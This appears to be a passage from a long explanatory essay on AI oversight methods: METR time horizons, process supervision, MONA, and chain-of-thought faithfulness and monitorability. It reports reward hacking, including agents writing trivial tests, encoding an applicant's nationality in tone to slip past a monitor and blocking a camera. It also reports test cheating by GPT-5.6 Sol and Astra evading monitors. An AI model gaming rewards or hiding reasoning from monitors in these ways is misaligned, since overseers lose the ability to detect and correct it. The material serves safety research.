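The scope limit costs little if a model can do only small pieces of work anyway. METR's *time horizon* gives some idea of how quickly that changed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has this form:

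P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, h, is the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. If b = 1, its predicted success rate is 80% on tasks a quarter of that length.

The estimates up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January.

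| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | No reliable upper bound |

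The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so the January estimates are slightly out of date.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a time horizon describes how difficult a task is, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent, or any single model call, runs for 16 hours. Each test also combines a model with a scaffold and allows many steps, so the horizon measures what the whole agent can do.

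METR leaves out long tasks that are easy to split, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. This kind of work went badly in Ought's relay, and agents have improved at it without anyone finding a good way to divide it.

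In 2023, a developer who wanted hours of work from GPT-4 had to cut the job into pieces of a few minutes anyway, so limiting the scope of each call sacrificed almost no capability. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was four times as long as one of Ought's 15-minute workspaces. A developer who still used such small pieces a year later would have given up much of what the model could do.

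The exact values are uncertain. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR didn't consider any of these figures reliable.

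The horizon also doesn't apply to all work. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. He or she also warned that some jobs are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, and that the existing tasks can't measure horizons at 99% success. Most of METR's tasks are self-contained and have results a computer can score, whereas people's work often depends on colleagues and unstated background knowledge.

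METR went on to test longer and less tidy work, and published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On work like this, people may still have good practical reasons to keep a model's share of the task small.

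### Short calls inside long runs

Developers still use short, isolated calls in some systems, such as Moonshot's subagents and recursive language models. Some harnesses restart a long run from a condensed history, and many systems give one call a narrow role, such as checking another call's work.

The reasons for keeping each model call short and narrow are mostly practical, such as speeding up searches or handling texts too long for one call. Meyerson and colleagues argued that narrow calls are also safer, but their experiment was about reliability and cost.

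If developers use isolation to cut costs and improve reliability, they will probably drop it wherever it no longer helps. In Brilliantov and colleagues' comparison, a developer choosing by medal rate would already have removed the subagents.

A subagent that sees only ten papers can't coordinate a plan across all forty, even if the developer divided the work only to save time. But the orchestrator chooses what each subagent sees, receives all the results, and keeps track of the goal throughout. In Ought's scheme, even the person at the top of the tree had only 15 minutes. To get the same protection now, a developer would also have to limit the orchestrator, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this could reduce performance substantially.

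## Rewarding steps instead of results

A developer can keep every call to a model short and still train the model to aim for the wrong thing. In a 2022 essay for Ought that was mainly about this problem, Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that developers should reward sensible steps instead of good results.

### The case for process supervision

Stuhlmüller and Byun's first argument was that rewarding steps could make AI useful for more tasks. Training on results works best when the results arrive quickly. A company can tell within minutes whether a video kept someone watching or a message changed someone's mind. But developers can't wait 30 years to learn whether a model correctly predicted the long-term consequences of a vaccine, and policy decisions and alignment research have similar delays. If developers can train only on results, AI may get better at persuading people much faster than at helping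 them work out what is true. Feedback on steps doesn't have to wait for the results, so Ought hoped it would let AI help with slower tasks too, provided that someone could split them into steps a person can judge.

The second argument was about safety. Measures such as revenue or user ratings don't fully distinguish what is good from what only seems good. A weak system can do little to exploit that gap, but for a stronger one the easiest way to a high score may be to tamper with a sensor or corrupt the institution that does the measuring. If the reward never depends on the final score, inflating that score earns no extra reward.

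One of the essay's examples is an AI that advises a company on trades, product launches and hiring.

| Design | How the adviser learns |
|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Training reinforces decisions that were followed by high returns |
| In between | A supervisor picks out several actions that look about equally good beforehand, and a model that predicts long-term returns chooses among them |
| Process-based | The adviser imitates actions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and the supervisor has AI tools for evaluating them thoroughly |

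Suppose the adviser could raise this year's returns by hiding a fault in a product. Outcome-based training reinforces hiding the fault if it stays hidden long enough. Process-based training reinforces this only if the supervisor thinks hiding the fault is a good idea or doesn't realise the plan involves it. In the mixed design, the predictor can still rank the bad plan highest, but only if the supervisor has already approved it. Choosing among five approved plans leaves much less room to exploit a faulty measure than searching through every possible plan. Stuhlmüller and Byun thought the world would probably be in good shape if most advanced systems were largely process-based, with small amounts of outcome-based optimisation.

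The process-based adviser can still mislead the supervisor, since an action that only looks good earns as much approval as one that is good. So the argument for rewarding steps works only if misleading a careful person about one step is harder, or less dangerous, than gaming a measure of the final result.

### Foresight, hindsight and final results

Researchers have used "process supervision" for methods with quite different incentives. In the iron example, imagine a sound randomised trial that found no benefit from supplements, which is not what most users want to read. If the system keeps the trial, four in ten of its finished answers get five stars. If it drops the trial, eight in ten do. A developer could give feedback on that step in three ways:

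| Feedback | How the developer gets it | Average reward for keeping the trial | Average reward for dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human foresight | A person reads the trial and judges the decision, without seeing any ratings | 1 | 0 |
| Success rate of the step | The system finishes the answer many times from each option, and the developer counts the five-star ratings | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Final result | The system finishes the answer once, and its rating becomes the reward for every step | 0.4 | 0.8 |

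The success-rate method resembles process supervision because it scores each step, but it teaches the model to drop the trial for the same reason that rewarding the final result does. The rewards are the same on average, and the step scores are only less noisy. Of the three methods, only human foresight removes the incentive to please the user, because the judge has no information about the ratings.

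This distinction is easy to overlook in mathematics. Checking an answer against a key takes little effort and the key is hard to game, so a step's success rate is often a fair guide to its quality. But this measure still gives credit to a mistaken step that tends to lead to the right answer.

### Experiments in mathematics

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison, on a language task, of feedback on reasoning steps and feedback on final answers. It used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many wrong answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling.

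The difference was in the reasoning steps. A model can make two errors that cancel out and still get the right number, which is a serious fault in a system meant to teach children. To get the steps right, the team needed either human feedback on them or a learned model that imitated such feedback. Compared with the best earlier work, their best results cut wrong final answers from 16.8% to 12.7%. Among solutions with the right answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0% to 3.4%.

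OpenAI then tried harder problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. People labelled 800,000 steps in solutions written by a model, and OpenAI used the labels to train a *process reward model*, a network that estimates whether each step is correct. For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions, and OpenAI selected the one that the reward model rated most likely to be correct at every step. This method solved 78% of a representative set of problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers.

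OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims an alignment benefit too, because the method directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because it used the reward model to choose among finished solutions and didn't train the model that wrote them to score highly. It doesn't show whether a model trained that way would learn to reason well or to write steps that fool the scorer. A step in algebra is also right or wrong regardless of what comes next, whereas someone supervising a business adviser has to predict the consequences of the advice.

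Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, used scores for separate steps as rewards in training. Accuracy rose on the grade-school problems but, to their surprise, fell on MATH. The results depended heavily on how they combined the step scores into one reward.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that had learned largely from automatic checks of its final answers. Its report lists process reward models among the things that hadn't worked, for three reasons:

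1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models didn't label steps well enough, and labelling by people doesn't scale.
3. A model in training learns to exploit a learned reward model. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the whole procedure.

DeepSeek accepted that process reward models are useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, which is how OpenAI had used one. Its objections are about resources and performance, but the last two are also problems for Ought. If people can't judge enough steps, a model has to judge them instead, and the system being trained can then learn to game that model.

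### Step rewards in agent training

Agents gave developers a new reason to reward steps. An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so a single reward at the end says little about which actions helped. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists several methods that add feedback along the way:

- **StepTool** rewards each use of a tool for working properly and for contributing to the task.
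- **HISR** scores segments of a run and adjusts the scores with hindsight.
- **ARCO** writes a marking scheme for each step, and updates both the schemes and the rewards as the agent learns.
- **ARBOR** keeps a store of reusable marking schemes for search agents and adds the resulting scores to the ordinary reward. This gives training something to work with when several attempts at a task have equally good or bad results.

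These methods are mostly meant to get more learning out of each run, and the ones that use hindsight or measure contribution to the task make the step score depend on the result. Moonshot also gave its orchestrator extra rewards along the way, but only temporarily. Ought's argument, by contrast, requires keeping the result out of the reward altogether.

Step rewards can also lead to reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes agents that call a tool because the procedure requires it, then ignore what the tool returned. The survey still recommends dense feedback on steps as a defence, since an agent rewarded only for the final state is free to find shortcuts to it.

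### How MONA works

Suppose a developer has honest human judgements of every step. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still misuse them, because it doesn't train a step on its own reward alone. At step i it favours the action with the highest expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … (up to the end of the task)

where r is the reward for a step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An action that makes future rewards easier to get therefore earns credit for them, even if it does so by spoiling the judge's later evaluations.

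Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed cutting this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the team worked at Google DeepMind. At step i, MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᵢ + Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The optimisation is short-sighted, but the agent can still learn long plans because the overseer approves of steps that are useful later. All of the agent's foresight is meant to come from plans that make sense to the overseer.

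The method targets *multi-step reward hacking*, where at least two steps are needed to get the undeserved reward and neither is enough alone. Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A rater scores the tests, and the program's score depends on how many of those tests it passes. With γ = 1 and some made-up scores:

| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the program | What ordinary training counts at the first step | What MONA counts at the first step |
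|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Very easy tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests because they make the second score easy to get. MONA favours the thorough ones as long as the rater slightly prefers them, even if nobody recognises the easy tests as cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this in a causal model of the set-up. Ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence every later state and reward, whereas MONA limits that incentive to the current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent could therefore still try to mislead the overseer about its current step.

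### Three tests of MONA

The team built three small environments in which ordinary reinforcement learning was likely to cause multi-step reward hacking. In the main comparisons, MONA and ordinary training received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

**Writing tests.** The first environment was the coding task above, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. The model already programmed so well that the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement. A language model rated whether the agent's tests were valid and correct, but wasn't told to check how much they covered. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests and then programs that did little more than pass them. It got a higher measured score than the agent trained with MONA, but did worse on hidden, high-quality tests.

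MONA didn't stop the agent from cheating within one step. Sometimes the agent wrote a program that listed each expected test and its answer, and the team had to add a small penalty for long programs to discourage this.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's main authors, Filan (2025) also asked why the first step's reward would favour anything better than a trivial test, since a trivial test can be perfectly correct. Lindner answered that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that a human judge would too. He also said that the team hadn't tried a rater that scored correctness alone. With such a rater, MONA wouldn't push the agent towards easy tests or away from them, so much would depend on what the model tended to write before training.

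**Loan applications.** In the second environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first summarised a made-up loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

The agent with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, but it got nearly every decision right, which shouldn't have been possible without using the applicant's nationality. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries. When the applicant was Welsh, it described a $5,000 loan as small relative to their income. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same loan was "still significant" because little income was left after expenses. The MONA agent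 scored about 70%, the best possible result without using nationality, and changing the nationality made almost no difference to its decisions.

This is good evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to pass on information in code, but weaker evidence that it can teach a model to evade monitors. In one run the team accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

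**A blocked camera.** The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, after which the camera would end the game. An agent that planned far enough ahead could push one box in front of the camera, then push both boxes into the hole and collect the reward twice. Agents that optimised over longer horizons learned to do this, but MONA, which looks one step ahead, did not. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task properly, but there was still a range of horizons at which it succeeded without cheating.

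Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the data the team had released for a neural-network version of this game. The agent with ordinary training cheated in 91.5% of games, and the MONA agent cheated in none.

### Where the approval comes from

MONA is only as safe as its approval. Farquhar and colleagues arrange the options roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves steps that would help.
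2. The overseer estimates how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. The main experiments worked like this.
3. A stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the estimate.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and bases approval on the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer uses that result.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real world, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

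A prediction market already carries some risk. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score and never mention the reason. The overseer would then approve of the hidden message without understanding it.

The team also tested approval based on results. They had a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from each summary, and used its success as the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, and the frozen model picked up the signal. The reward hacking came back even though each step had its own score and the training was fully short-sighted. This confirms, in a real training run, that judging a step by foresight differs from judging it by its success rate.

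Having people approve every step would take a lot of labour, so Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer in the camera game with a learned one. None of these agents cheated noticeably, but the best of them did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The agents may have learned too little, because Heath gave them a few thousand training steps at most, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that hardly does anything is also unlikely to cheat, so the pilot can't show whether learned approval is safe.

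### What MONA gives up

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never learn such a move, since no overseer would have approved of it beforehand. In Go this is only a disadvantage, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when the reward is flawed, people may be unable to tell whether a move they don't understand is brilliant or a new way of cheating.

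A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer, since judging a plan is often easier than thinking of one. But it will almost by definition score lower on the training measure than an agent that optimises the measure directly. Developers also have to choose a step size small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within one step, and for a very capable agent that might be very small. They can compromise by letting the agent optimise over the next few steps and using approval for everything after that, which tends to improve performance but allows some multi-step cheating again.

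Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought reward hacking was still easy enough to notice and fix. They wanted the method ready for systems where it wouldn't be. Their advice against using it yet quickly became outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol's spying through intermediate submissions is a multi-step hack of the kind MONA is meant to prevent, although METR did notice it.

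### Byrnes's critique and the replies

The idea behind MONA is older than the name. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) criticised a version that Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had got mainly from Paul Christiano. In that version, the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world, then proposes an action. Auditors examine a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and each verdict trains only the thinking that led to that proposal.

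Byrnes at first found the label "process-based" misleading. The sequence of proposals looks sensible from outside, but each proposal is itself the *outcome* of thinking that nobody can read. Karnofsky's version limits the time for that thinking, but the limit could be several hours, and nothing restricts how complex or unreadable the thinking is. Ought, by contrast, wanted to keep the unreadable part small.

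Byrnes agreed that the scheme solves the problem it targets. If an AI gains a little money or influence improperly and its results improve, ordinary training reinforces the behaviour, and the next attempt may be bolder. Under the scheme, this can't happen because the training signal never depends on real-world consequences. He still had two objections.

The first worry was that an AI might acquire bad goals in some other way. To produce good proposals, it would have to plan, invent strategies and anticipate what the auditors would think. It would probably also come to care about things beyond the next audit, because auditors care about the future and having its own expectations about the future would help it predict their verdicts. Such an AI could behave well in every audit and then act on its own goals when it had a real opportunity. Byrnes wrote that limiting the AI to short periods of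 thinking would remove most of this worry, but he doubted that such an AI could get much useful work done.

He felt more strongly about the second objection, which was the loss of capability. He asked readers to imagine an employee who believes, each time they write an email, that the world will end just before they press "send" and that their boss will then judge the email. The employee never cares whether anyone reads it. Byrnes thought an AI with this outlook would struggle with several kinds of work:

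- **Steps that depend on context.** An AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel bolts. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't pick it out from a million similar questions that lead nowhere. To do so, the auditor might have to repeat much of the project.
- **Finding things out.** An AI says it is unsure about laser safety rules and wants to buy the official standard for $225. It may already know the answer. Training rewards requests that look reasonable to the auditor, whether or not the AI needs the information.
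- **Good ideas that people can't follow,** such as Move 37.

Byrnes assumed a future AI that learns mostly by reinforcement learning, somewhat as a human brain does during its life. He said his conclusions might not hold for language models, and worried that there might be good answers to his complaints that he hadn't thought of.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah published a blog post alongside the MONA paper, and Byrnes asked in the comments whether theirs was the same idea. One of the authors replied that it was, and that he too had probably got it from Christiano. The paper's contribution was to state the idea precisely, distinguish it from other things called process supervision, and test it.

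The post largely concedes that MONA may not stop an agent with bad goals. MONA removes an incentive, but the agent might still reason about its own goals and choose a step that commits its later selves to a harmful plan. A series of steps that each look best to people might also lead to disaster.

The authors were more optimistic about capability. Another commenter expected an agent trained this way to use a computer to end up taking actions that look good but achieve nothing. The authors replied that the overseer sees everything the agent has done so far, and could safely see the immediate effect of each action as well. If the agent opens a restaurant's menu by mistake, the overseer should approve of going back and then of clicking on the booking link. The agent might be somewhat inefficient, but not useless.

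This works for booking a table. In the aeroplane project, the overseer would have the full record but would still need to understand it, which was the drawback Byrnes had pointed out. Another participant in the discussion suggested having AI debaters argue over which step is best, with a human judge who marks down any leap they can't follow. That would make long records easier to judge, but it would also introduce the problem of arguments whose flaw nobody can find.

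MONA's experiments can't settle the disagreement. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and a rater could judge the first one without much background. The researchers had tried more realistic tasks but struggled to get even ordinary reinforcement learning to work over many steps. They expected this to become easier and hoped others would continue the work, since the core team had moved on to other projects. Developers have since trained agents on much longer tasks, but no test of MONA on a larger language model appears to have been published by late 2026.

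## Passing information between steps in readable text

MONA and Ought's proposals both need people to judge an agent's steps, so the steps must be readable. Ought's question trees were readable because workers communicated only in writing. The general claim is that people can inspect a system if everything passed between its steps is in plain language. This holds only if the words have their ordinary meaning and each step is too weak to do anything dangerous without writing it down.

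### Thinking aloud

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham applied this idea to a single model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers had recently found that reasoning this way improved models' scores on mathematics and logic problems. Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", in which automated tools would scan the reasoning for signs of deception or power-seeking and block the model's next action if they found any.

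The scan is useful only if the reasoning is what Lanham called authentic. Roger (2023), in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, divides this into three requirements:

- **Straightforward:** the text contains no hidden information.
- **Complete:** it includes every important step.
- **Causal:** the answer really depends on the steps in the text.

Ought said it was making a similar bet but used isolated calls to enforce the last two requirements. An isolated call can't rely on an earlier step unless that step is passed to it.

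Other readers saw problems. One pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to explain everything will lose to one that doesn't. The same reader expected that rewarding models for correct conclusions would lead them to pack more meaning into each word than people do. Another noted that an AI might cause a disaster as a side effect of a large project without thinking about the people affected. Its reasoning could then meet all three requirements, and the scanner would still find nothing.

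Roger asked how much of this a safety case needs. He put forward three hypotheses:

1. The first systems able to automate all cognitive work will have language models at their core.
2. These models won't be able to find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single pass through their layers.
3. They will solve complex tasks by writing English.

He thought all three had about a 20% chance of being true if such systems arrived before 2030. For the second, he assumed that a model would have fewer than 2,000 layers. A person takes minutes to come up with a complex deception, and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, so the person's brain can take over 100,000 consecutive steps. A model can get past its limit by writing. If it writes 4,000 tokens and one in ten helps, it gets 400 times as many useful steps in sequence.

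On these assumptions, Roger could drop completeness and causality. A model may skip steps or invent a justification for an easy answer, as long as it has to write down some of its plan to do the really dangerous tasks. He thought reinforcement learning might undo this by teaching models a written language more efficient than English that people couldn't read, or by making the text unnecessary.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

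Researchers now use two terms for what Lanham and Roger were after. *Faithfulness* is how well the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can use the text to predict or detect the behaviour they care about. Suppose an inspector of the iron system wants to catch answers that could hurt the user:

| What the model writes | What happened inside it | Faithful? | Does the text reveal the problem? |
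|---|---|---|---|
| It drops a trial because the sample is small | It dropped the trial because the user hoped for good news | No | No |
| It gives four irrelevant reasons for dropping the trial, then adds that the user will prefer the answer without it | Only the last reason mattered | Mostly not | Yes |
| It gives an accurate account of how it weighed the trials | It never considered that some people already have too much iron | Yes | Not directly |

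In the third case an alert reader might notice the omission, but would need to know about iron overload.

Monitorability is easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can set up tasks in which a model sometimes misbehaves and count how many cases a monitor catches. Tests of faithfulness are indirect, because nobody can observe a model's actual reasoning. A common method is to change the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a post about two Anthropic papers from July 2023, Lanham and colleagues reported that models relied on their written reasoning in some tasks and ignored it in others, and that this also varied with model size.

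### Separate contexts against one chain of thought

The second of those papers, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), tested Ought's claim about isolation. They compared three ways of prompting a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. One question they gave the model was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

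- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons freely in one call, then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition.** The model writes subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answers them all in the same call.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes the subquestions, and a fresh call answers each one without access to the original question. The model can then revise the remaining subquestions using the replies. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers.

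The test used 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four sets, including ones on elementary science and common misconceptions. To measure faithfulness, the researchers cut the reasoning short, or inserted a mistake and had the model continue from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the model probably hadn't relied on the text much. They also tried to bias the model by adding a remark from the user suggesting a wrong answer. The model never mentioned this remark in its reasoning, so a reader couldn't see what caused any drop in accuracy.

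| Measure | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is better) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Splitting the question within one call made the model rely more on its text but left it even more open to the user's suggestion. Only answering the subquestions in separate contexts reduced the suggestion's influence much, because those calls never received it. Some of the effect remained, probably because the calls that wrote the subquestions and chose the final answer still had access to the suggestion. The three methods did about equally well in another test, where the correct answer to every worked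 example was "A".

Isolation lowered accuracy compared with chain of thought, though. The model scored 79.7% with worked examples but no written reasoning. Chain of thought raised that score by 6.3 points and factored decomposition by only 2.1, so isolation lost two-thirds of the benefit of reasoning. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that made no sense without its context, got no useful reply, and repeated it.

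The mistake test would also count a strong model as less faithful if it noticed an inserted error and corrected it, even if it had read the text carefully. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledged that their measures were limited because they had no access to the model's true reasoning. They also tested only one model, on fairly short questions.

### Reading a trained model's reasoning

Once developers began training models to write long chains of thought, the strongest models produced readable reasoning without a special scaffold. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that this was a valuable opportunity for safety but might not last. They asked developers to consider how their design and training decisions would affect it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says Humans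 Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, 2026).

Korbak gave two reasons for optimism in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The first, which is close to Roger's second hypothesis, is that a sufficiently complicated computation doesn't fit inside the network, so some of it has to appear in the text. The second is that models tend to write out their plans even when they don't need to, and often failed to leave something out of their reasoning when told to.

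Later in 2025 OpenAI built 13 evaluations of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning. According to Winsome Marketing's summary of the study, leading models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that had only the model's actions, and longer reasoning generally helped.

Readable text was useful to investigators after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model…*).

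Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The decline also affects monitors with access to the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding of "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths". When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded.

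Both of Korbak's reasons now look weaker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more than earlier models without a chain of thought. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks it can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra is also much better at following instructions about what its reasoning should contain, an ability called *controllability*. Forkast gives scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. High controllability makes the reasoning text less trustworthy because the model can choose what to leave out.

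OpenAI doesn't know why controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models. An obvious possible cause is a grader that reads the reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce it without changing its behaviour. Many researchers therefore want to keep the chain of thought away from the graders that set rewards. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra, so this precaution may be necessary but evidently isn't enough.

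This precaution conflicts with process-based supervision, which rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse. A developer who wants to use the reasoning as evidence has to avoid that kind of feedback, or at least exempt some of the text from it.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else, so Astra may be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little written reasoning. It also broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, in both training and deployment, but treats this as a backup to the model's own alignment. It expects that a similar decline in monitorability in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour. Its researchers are looking at alternatives, including monitors that read a network's internal activity.

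### Reasoning in vectors

An ordinary language model writes its intermediate results as tokens. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each one carries at most about 16 bits. Some designs use *latent reasoning* instead, which feeds back a vector without putting it into words. The vector is a list of numbers from inside the network. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits, though a network would use only part of that.

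The post *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* explains the attraction. Much of a chain of thought consists of words like "the" and "is", which cost computation and do little work, and some useful thoughts may not fit into words at all. Researchers have tried two main versions:

| Design | What the model feeds back | What a reader can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | A token after each pass through the layers | All the intermediate tokens |
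| Looped layers (Geiping and colleagues, 2025) | A vector, several times before each token | All the tokens, with more hidden computation between them |
| Continuous thoughts (Hao and colleagues at Meta, 2024) | A vector from one reasoning step to the next | No words for the latent steps |

At least one leading developer, OpenAI, uses a limited form of this. In early September 2026 The Information reported that its model Astra has looped layers. OpenAI's researchers objected to the alarm this caused, but Kahn reports that they said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought. Pachocki said that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) estimates from this that Astra runs through its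 loop three or four times. None of these reports suggests that Astra passes vectors from one reasoning step to the next, as Hao and colleagues' design does.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, thought the reaction was overblown because looping just reuses layers. The small model Nanbeige4.2-3B, for example, runs the same 22 layers twice, so it is 44 layers deep without extra weights. On this view, a looped model is no harder to monitor than an ordinary one of the same depth. OpenAI also attributes the change in Astra's controllability to something other than its architecture.

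The worry is more about what developers might do next. Making an ordinary model deeper means training a larger network, but a developer might be able to increase the number of loops in a finished looped model. Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 loops and could run it with 64. Ryan Greenblatt asked whether Astra has an adjustable number of loops that is currently set low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

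So far, larger looped models have used fewer loops. The largest in the academic literature, Loopie, uses two. This comes from a mostly unchecked literature summary by a language model, so it may be wrong.

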